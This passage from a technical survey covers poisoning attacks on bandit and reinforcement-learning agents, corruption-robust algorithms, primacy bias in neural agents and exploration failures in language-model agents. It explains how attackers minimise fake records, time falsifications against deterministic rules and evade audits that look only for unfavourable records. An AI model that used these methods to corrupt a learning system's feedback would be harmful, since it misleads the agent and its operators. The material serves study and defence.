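With two actions, success-or-failure rewards and a million steps, their formulas give about 350 records if the promoted action works 30% of the time, and about 59,000, equal to 6% of the number of steps, if it almost never works.

The increase comes from the limit on valid rewards. If the promoted action is already nearly as bad as any action can be, false records can't make its competitors look much worse. The attacker also has to make the promoted action look better than it is, and this error fades as the agent uses the action. After T genuine observations, n favourable fake records raise its average by only about n/T. As this lead shrinks, the attacker needs more unfavourable records about the competitors, and their number grows in proportion to T² ln T / n². The total number of fake records is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3), ignoring the logarithm.

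Zeng, Poon and colleagues prove that in this case, any attack with the lowest possible cost must include a substantial share of records that make the promoted action look good. An audit that checks only for suspiciously bad records about competitors would therefore miss part of the attack. Earlier theory focused on making competitors look bad, but sellers who buy reviews usually ask for favourable ones about their own products.

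Neither set of results shows how well audits work. Zeng, He and colleagues study an agent that accepts all feedback, and leave anomaly detection and audits of individual actions to future work. They do find that attacks can require more fake records if genuine observations of an action keep arriving in proportion to T even when the agent doesn't choose it. The genuine observations dilute the fake ones, so the attacker may need a number of records proportional to T as well. A designer could create this flow by making the agent test every action at a constant rate, but the agent would then lose reward as the epsilon-greedy agent does.

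### Attacks on the transition model

By falsifying transitions, an attacker can mislead an agent into adopting an entire policy. Rakhsha and Radanovic consider attackers who target a particular policy and agents that maximise reward over an unlimited period. In the offline setting, the agent plans in the poisoned environment. In the online setting, it learns from poisoned feedback as it acts. They give upper and lower bounds on the attacker's cost and conclude that the attacker can easily teach the agent any target policy under mild conditions. An earlier version, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), contains separate theorems for poisoned rewards and poisoned transitions in each setting.

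That earlier version also distinguishes these attacks from test-time attacks, which interfere with an agent after it has learned its policy. Training-time poisoning is mathematically the same problem as machine teaching, in which a teacher selects data that lead a learner to a chosen conclusion, except that here the teacher is hostile.

Cowan and colleagues' rigged test doesn't show how MDP-UCB would perform against an attacker who optimises the false data, because they didn't calculate the smallest set of counts that would produce a particular policy.

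### Algorithms that tolerate corruption

A designer can try to limit the damage instead of detecting each false record. Lykouris and colleagues measure an attack by its total size, called the corruption budget:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \big|\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)\big|$$

Here r_t(a) is the genuine reward that action a would give on step t, and r̃_t(a) is the reward after the attacker's change. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each step adds at most 1 to the total corruption. The attacker knows the past and the probability of each action but must choose the changes before the agent draws its action.

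In active arm elimination, a method closely related to UCB, the agent uses all the remaining actions in turn and calculates a range of plausible means for each. When one action's range lies entirely below another's, the agent permanently drops the lower one. False rewards on the first O(ln T) steps, where T is the total number of steps, can therefore make the agent drop the best action.

False rewards with a total size of C can shift an average of n observations by at most C/n. If the designer knows C, the agent can widen each range by that amount, and the best action then survives with high probability. To reject an action that is worse by Δ, the agent has to make C/n small compared with Δ, which takes on the order of C/Δ extra uses. Each use loses Δ, so the extra loss is of order C, even if no attack occurs.

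To avoid this loss in clean runs, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the method. On each step, the agent uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. With C = 100, the slow copy receives about 1 unit of corruption on average, because the attacker can't tell in advance which steps will use the slow copy. When the slow copy rejects an action, the fast copy rejects it too. If the fast copy has wrongly dropped the best action, it eventually runs out of actions, and the agent then follows the slow copy.

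When C is unknown, the agent runs about log₂ T copies and uses copy number ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). For C = 100, the seventh copy runs on one step in 128 and sees less than one unit of corruption on average. It needs 128 times as many steps to reject an action as it would if it ran alone, and the agent may use that action in the faster copies during this time. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

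$$\sum_{a\ \text{inferior}} \frac{K\,C\ln(KT/\delta) + \ln T}{\Delta_a}\;\ln(KT/\delta)$$

where Δ_a is the amount by which action a is worse than the best. The damage from an attack is proportional to C, but the bound multiplies it by K/Δ_a and logarithmic factors.

Gupta and colleagues removed the division by Δ_a from this term with an algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It divides the run into epochs, each usually about four times as long as the last. At the end of each epoch, it estimates how far each action falls short of the best, using only data from that epoch. In the next epoch, it uses each action a number of times inversely proportional to the square of that estimate, up to a limit. It never drops an action, so a good action that looked bad gets tested again in every epoch.

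Some influence from old false data remains, because an action that looked bad gets fewer uses and so a less precise estimate. In the proof, this influence falls by a factor of eight per epoch. The damage it can cause therefore halves even as the epochs grow fourfold, and the sum stays proportional to C. With high probability, regret is at most of order

$$K\,C + \sum_{a\ \text{inferior}} \frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{K\ln T}{\delta}\Big)$$

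Suppose there are ten actions, nine of them each 0.1 worse than the best, and C = 1,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the corruption term is 900,000 in Lykouris and colleagues' bound and 10,000 in Gupta and colleagues' bound. An agent can lose at most 100,000 over a million steps, so the first bound is too large to be informative for a run of that length.

But BARBAR's constants are also large. With two actions that differ by 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a million steps, the published algorithm would still be using both actions about equally at the end of the run. Even without an attack, its regret would be about 50,000, half that of an agent that always chose the worse action. The theorem shows how regret grows with C and T, but anyone using the algorithm for a run of that length would have to tune and retest it.

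The factor K comes from attacks that affect a whole epoch. If false rewards make the best action look worthless for an epoch of length C, BARBAR loses its earlier information about all the actions. It then tests each about C times in the next epoch and loses about (K − 1)C in reward. Gupta and colleagues show that the factor disappears if the agent knows C, the best action's mean or the smallest difference between the best action and the others. They leave open whether an algorithm without such knowledge could avoid the factor.

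*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) surveys later extensions of these methods to agents that predict rewards from features, compare actions in pairs or share information with other agents. It adds an extension for agents that show users a ranked list.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

No algorithm can reduce the damage much below C in the worst case. Lykouris and colleagues give an example with two actions, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. The attacker makes them look identical for the first C steps. Even if the agent knows C and has unlimited computing power, it can only guess which action is better during those steps, so it loses about C/2 in genuine reward.

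Regret under attack depends on which rewards are counted. Some algorithms designed for fully adversarial rewards keep regret to the order of √T, however much the attacker changes. This regret compares the agent's observed rewards, including false ones, with those of the best single action. Gupta and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for click fraud or fake reviews, since a false click brings the site no benefit. An algorithm can have low regret on the observed rewards because gains on false steps offset losses on genuine ones. If only genuine rewards are counted, there is again a loss of order C.

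Even if false rewards count, an agent with logarithmic regret in clean problems remains vulnerable. Lykouris and colleagues prove that for any such agent with two actions, some attack with a budget C between two chosen powers of T causes regret of order C with a fixed positive probability. The agent tests an apparently inferior action so rarely that there must be a long period in which it does so only a few times. An attacker who falsifies the data before that period can make the best action look inferior, and the agent then collects almost no data to correct the mistake.

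The loss in the example is unavoidable because the agent has to act while the false data arrive. With a poisoned log, the agent can instead ignore the log and start afresh, losing only the benefit that an accurate log would have brought. In choosing whether to use the log, it faces the same decision as with honest but biased records, except that experience with earlier logs may be little help in predicting how far an attacker would go.

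### A rigged start and an attacker who stays

An agent can defend itself against false data with fairly little added regret if the false data stop arriving. Gupta and colleagues consider corruption confined to the first C steps, where C is unknown. The agent runs active arm elimination but discards all its data and restarts at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The first restart after step C removes all the false data, and it comes at most about C steps later. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is of order C plus the usual regret from exploration.

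If this agent begins the two-action example with 310 planted observations, which count as its first 310 steps, it starts over at step 512 and can lose only about 20 before then. An agent with the same record that follows the simplified UCB rule doesn't return to the better action within a million steps and loses about 100,000. But restarting also discards genuine data, so the agent has to learn about the actions from scratch about twenty times in a million steps.

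Restarts give much less protection against an attacker who stays, because the attacker can mislead the agent again after each restart. If the agent used the simplified UCB rule between restarts, about 3,000 misleading observations would be enough for the whole run, compared with 307 without restarts. Those 3,000 observations are still only 0.3% of the steps.

BARBAR and the method with several copies can handle corruption at any time if the attacker can't see the agent's random choice before altering the reward. Suppose the agent picks the better action at random on 1% of steps. An attacker who sees each choice alters the reward only on those steps. An attacker who must decide in advance has to falsify the better action's reward on every step, which uses a hundred times as much of the budget. Liu and Shroff say this difference is why their results are so much more pessimistic than those for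 corruption-robust algorithms.

Randomness protects an agent only if its choices are unpredictable. Lykouris and colleagues point out that an attacker can calculate in advance when a deterministic rule such as KL-UCB will try the best action, then falsify the data from only those steps. Their guarantees assume that the agent chose the actions that produced the data, so they don't directly cover fake records for actions the attacker picks.

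A test with rigged counts is therefore relevant to security only if the designer can protect the feedback channel once the agent is running.

### Robust learning in MDPs

In an MDP, the budget has to cover false transitions as well as false rewards. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a single measure for both in episodic MDPs, where the agent starts again after every H steps. The corruption in episode t is

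$$c_t = H\,\sup_{x,a}\,\sup_{V}\,\big|(\mathcal{T}V)(x,a) - (\mathcal{T}_tV)(x,a)\big|$$

The operator 𝒯 adds an action's immediate reward to the expected value of the next state, and 𝒯_t does the same in the corrupted environment. V can assign each state any value between 0 and 1. The formula is therefore the largest error that the corruption could cause in the value of any action.

Suppose an attacker lowers the overhaul's real success rate from 0.8 to 0.1 during one episode. The largest possible error is 0.7, which occurs when one state has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0. In a ten-step episode, the attacker then uses 7 units of the budget. Falsifying a transition can therefore use more of the budget than falsifying a bandit reward on one step, because the error can affect the rest of the episode.

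In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) developed the first episodic reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate corruption in both rewards and transitions. The algorithms combine optimistic exploration with eliminating actions, because optimism alone can rely too heavily on corrupted estimates. They don't require the amount of corruption as an input. Their regret is close to the best possible without corruption and increases gradually with the total corruption.

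These guarantees concern MDPs with regular restarts. Cowan and colleagues studied a continuous run in which the agent maximises its average reward, so the guarantees don't apply to their four algorithms. Without restarts, an agent that follows false data may also spend a long time in the states it reaches before it can test another route.

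## Early experience in neural-network agents

An agent with a table of counts can correct any estimate by collecting enough new data. The agents in the earlier examples stayed wrong because they stopped collecting data about an action. An agent that uses a neural network can stay wrong even when it already has the data needed to correct its estimate.

A network calculates all its estimates from one shared set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes them slightly to reduce the error on one small batch of examples at a time. How much a transition influences the network therefore depends on how often training uses it and on what the network has already learned. Many agents store their transitions in a replay buffer and draw batches from it at random. Early transitions spend longer in the buffer, so training uses them more. If all stored transitions are equally likely to be drawn,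 the expected number of times a transition from step i is drawn by step T is proportional to ln(T/i). In a run of a million steps, a transition from step 1,000 is expected to be drawn about ten times as often as one from step 500,000.

### Overtraining on the first transitions

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) gave the name primacy bias to an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that damages its later learning. They demonstrated it by using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. In SAC, one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their long-run value.

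A standard SAC agent updates its networks once per step. In the test, the agent collected 100 transitions, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then continued with standard training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions. Nobody had selected or altered the first 100 transitions. The repeated updates would not have affected a table of counts, because it counts each transition once however often the agent reads it.

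Nikishin and colleagues also checked whether such agents fail because they collect poor data. They trained a SAC agent with nine updates per step, and it performed badly. They then gave its stored transitions to a new agent with untrained networks and the same settings. Over ten runs, the new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected enough information but couldn't learn from it. The greedy agent in the machine example has the opposite problem, because no algorithm could learn the overhaul's success rate from a record of quick fixes.

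### Periodic resets

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically replaced some or all of the network's layers with untrained ones but kept the replay buffer. They tested this on three algorithms. SPR played 26 Atari games, while SAC and DrQ controlled simulated robots, with DrQ learning from images. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results, and the Atari and robot tasks use different scales.

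| Algorithm | What they reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All layers, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

The gains are between 26% and 34%, although the 95% confidence intervals for SAC overlap. Each score comes from the best setting found for that method. Resets helped more when the agent reused its data more heavily, and with 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score. They brought no major benefit on tasks where SAC already did well.

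Performance collapses after each reset, but it usually recovers within a few thousand steps because the new layers can learn from the whole buffer. Emptying the buffer as well hurt performance badly. By contrast, the restarts that Gupta and colleagues proposed against corrupted data discard every observation. Network resets correct the overuse of data, but if an attacker had planted the early transitions, they would stay in the buffer and the new layers would learn from them again.

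### Whether to reset the model or the policy

When an agent learns a transition model with a neural network, the model can overfit early transitions, and the networks that choose and evaluate actions can also overfit. The four algorithms of Cowan and colleagues avoid both problems because at every step they recalculate the model from counts and the values from the model.

In *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023) studied MBPO, which trains a SAC agent mostly on transitions generated by a learned model. Resetting the agent's networks made performance worse on a task with a simulated hopping robot. They then varied how often they updated the model and the agent. MBPO normally updates its model once every 250 steps. Doubling that rate made little difference, but multiplying it by five or ten reduced performance significantly. By contrast, updating the agent's networks more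 often kept improving performance up to about 80 updates per step, whereas ordinary SAC's performance already drops at 20.

Their explanation is that the model generates far more transitions than the agent collects, and errors in the generated transitions act like added variety in the training data, so the agent's networks seldom overfit. The model learns only from the real transitions, so it overfits more easily.

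Qiao and colleagues therefore reset the model instead. With ten times the usual rate of model updates, this significantly improved MBPO's results on three of four tasks and made the model more accurate on transitions typical of a good policy. Resets helped DreamerV2, another model-learning algorithm, much less. With the best settings for each condition, its average score on 20 control tasks was 762 without resets and 783 with them, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Model resets help mainly when the agent updates its model unusually often, so a lower update rate may work as well, though the agent might then need more data. The agents in these experiments again overtrained on ordinary data, so the results don't show how a learned model recovers from a false record.

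### Overfitting, lost plasticity or runaway values

Researchers still disagree about why early training does lasting damage. One explanation is that the network loses plasticity, its ability to learn something new. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms from earlier work: units that stop responding to any input, parameters that grow too large, and internal features that become nearly redundant. These don't always occur together. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause remains unknown.

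Hussing and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation, which concerns the critic. SAC trains its critic to predict the observed reward plus the critic's own estimate of what follows. Early data cover few actions, so the critic's estimates for the others can be far too high. Those estimates enter the training targets and can push the values higher still. Nikishin and colleagues found that once a critic's values had diverged, they could fail to return to normal even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The earlier conclusion that optimistic errors correct themselves therefore doesn't always hold for neural networks.

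Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two explanations by training SAC on three simulated robots with random noise in the observations or actions. To measure plasticity, they added random offsets to the critic's current outputs and trained a copy of it to match the result for a fixed number of steps. Plasticity is the share of the initial error that this training removes:

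$$\text{plasticity} = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

In the two hardest settings, the critic lost the most plasticity very early in training, and it lost more with noise. On the easiest task, though, noise helped the network stay plastic. Averaged over the three tasks, resets helped more as observation noise increased. But in the most dramatic failure, on the four-legged robot, the critic's values diverged. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that for SAC in noisy environments, preventing divergence matters more than preventing overfitting to early samples.

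The experiment had only five runs per setting. The noise averaged zero and lasted throughout, so the early data were less precise than usual but didn't favour a wrong action.

### When the early data are skewed

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made the early data unrepresentative by first training a network on labelled images of handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others. The i-th most common digit appeared with probability proportional to i^(−β), so at β = 1.2 the most common of the ten digits appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

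The more skewed the first stage was, the longer the network took to master the rare digits in the second, and the fewer parameters changed. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how many images the network could classify correctly at least once in several attempts. This number fell when the second stage used mostly common digits or equal numbers of each. With mostly rare digits, the number rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common ones. Networks that skipped the first stage did not show this decline.

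They attribute the delay to the network staying close to what it learned first. Some of the delay may come from a lack of useful feedback, because a network that seldom guesses a rare digit gets few rewards for doing so. They also use "primacy bias" more broadly than Nikishin and colleagues do, to include training before the agent began to act.

### Language models that never return to an option

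A language model used as an agent may drop an option after a few bad results and never collect the data that would show its mistake, as a greedy agent does. In the tests below, except where training is mentioned, the model's parameters stay fixed and it reads its earlier choices and results in its prompt, so it can't overtrain on early results during the run.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. In the main problem, the model chose among five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. They counted suffix failures, runs where the model never chooses the best option again after a given round. In 5 of 10 runs of 100 rounds with the basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best button in the second half. This happened in 48% of runs for a greedy algorithm, 2% for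 UCB and 1% for posterior sampling. In a longer test of 500 rounds, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of 20 runs.

The average reward would not have revealed this problem in the short runs. GPT-4's median reward over 100 rounds was slightly higher than UCB's because some runs settled on the best button early by luck. GPT-4 wasn't simply greedy, since it chose the button with the best record in only about half of the rounds.

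The only combination of model and prompt that succeeded was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average reward, and an instruction to reason step by step. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, its suffix failure rate was 3%, compared with 12% when the model received the raw history instead of the summary. All the results were genuine random draws, so these failures came from ordinary luck.

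### Tests of newer models

The failure persists in some newer models. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, one that answered correctly 60% of the time and one that did so 50% of the time. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds and kept using it, even when it was the less accurate one.

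Fifty rounds are too few to identify the better agent reliably. Someone who used each agent 25 times would see the worse one ahead in about 20% of runs. Choosing the wrong agent is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but committing after a few rounds is much stronger evidence. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found similar persistence in DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 on two-option bandits. The models rechecked the other option too rarely, and making their output more random did little to change their underlying strategy.

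Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found different errors when they gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated proteins. The table shows how often each model remeasured a protein and the true value of its final choice, on a generated set of proteins and on real data for the protein GB1. The best possible value is 8.76 in both. The last row shows a simple scripted strategy that tries small changes to its current best protein.

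| Agent | Repeat measurements, generated set | Final choice, generated set | Final choice, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 4.90 |
| Scripted strategy | 24% | 7.87 | 6.09 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Opus 4.7 kept returning to proteins they had already measured and tried too few new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro often chose a winner after a single measurement. Current models therefore don't all make the same mistake. These figures don't measure suffix failures directly, because they don't show whether a model tries a protein again after a low first reading. Karim and Keon gave the models no tools and no memory beyond the history in each prompt, so the results may not apply to agents that have either.

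Step-by-step reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model explore more. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), exploration came up in 92% of the reasoning models' recorded reasoning, but a stronger stated intention to explore didn't lead to rarer or more novel choices. The models stayed closer to their own history than all but one of the comparison policies. Agents that could consult a UCB tool also explored less well than the tool itself.

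Bad results don't always make a model avoid an action. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models just after one of their commands to a software tool had failed. Recording the failure in the prompt made all six more likely to issue exactly the same command. Their most likely output repeated it in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command's text in the prompt, because the models tended to copy it.

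An option's name can also mislead an agent, even when the data do not. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave options names that suggested which was best. The rewards were accurate, but misleading names gave the models a wrong prior, like those discussed earlier. On a scale where 0 is the best possible regret and 1 the worst, Qwen3-32B's regret after nine turns with three options rose from 0.00 with helpful names to 0.79 with misleading ones. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 1.00 in a version about clothing, where it never tried a second option. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all the options, and its regret rose only from 0.13 to 0.27.

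None of these tests puts a deliberately unrepresentative record in the prompt, although this would be easy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 30-round histories produced by other algorithms and recorded its next choice. The same method with rigged results would closely resemble the test with sixty transitions.

### Remedies for language models

Telling a model to explore has had mixed results. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that explicit instructions significantly improved exploration in older models such as GPT-4. But in Choi and colleagues' larger experiments, models told to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than agents that chose partners at random.

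Training also has mixed effects. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found that reinforcement learning on a model's own reasoning increased its exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandits and found that training lowered their regret but made suffix failures more frequent. The trained models chose the best option either almost always or very rarely. Designers who looked only at average regret would miss this, just as they would miss the regret tails discussed earlier.

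A more direct solution is to let an algorithm control exploration. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) has language models carry out the steps of posterior sampling. One model updates the beliefs, another draws a hypothesis, and a third chooses the best action under that hypothesis. Choi and colleagues substantially improved exploration and task performance by using a UCB rule to choose which agent to consult.

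Karim and Keon found that a list of untried proteins helped the models that repeated too many measurements more than a summary of past results did. With the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 closed most of their gap to the scripted strategy on GB1. The right remedy therefore depends on whether a model lacks new options or fails to recheck old ones.

### Why the tabular guarantees don't carry over

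The regret proofs for bandits and tabular MDPs assume that the exploration rule brings the agent back to a neglected action often enough, and that the new observations improve its estimate at a known rate. A language model that chooses actions freely based on its prompt can break the first assumption, because nothing forces it to retry neglected actions.

A UCB bonus shrinks as observations accumulate, but if a neural network has become hard to retrain, its error can stay large. The bonus would then disappear before the network had corrected its estimate, and the agent could abandon a good action despite having plenty of data about it.

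Nikishin and colleagues describe primacy bias as specific to agents that use function approximation, such as neural networks, and leave a theory of it to future work. They add that the temporary collapses in performance after resets are undesirable when the goal is to minimize regret.

Adding a UCB rule restores a guarantee only when the rule's assumptions hold. Choi and colleagues prove that their method's expected regret grows no faster than √T ln T if each agent's expected reward is a fixed weighted sum of known features. In their experiments, the agents change their answers as they interact, so this assumption may not hold.
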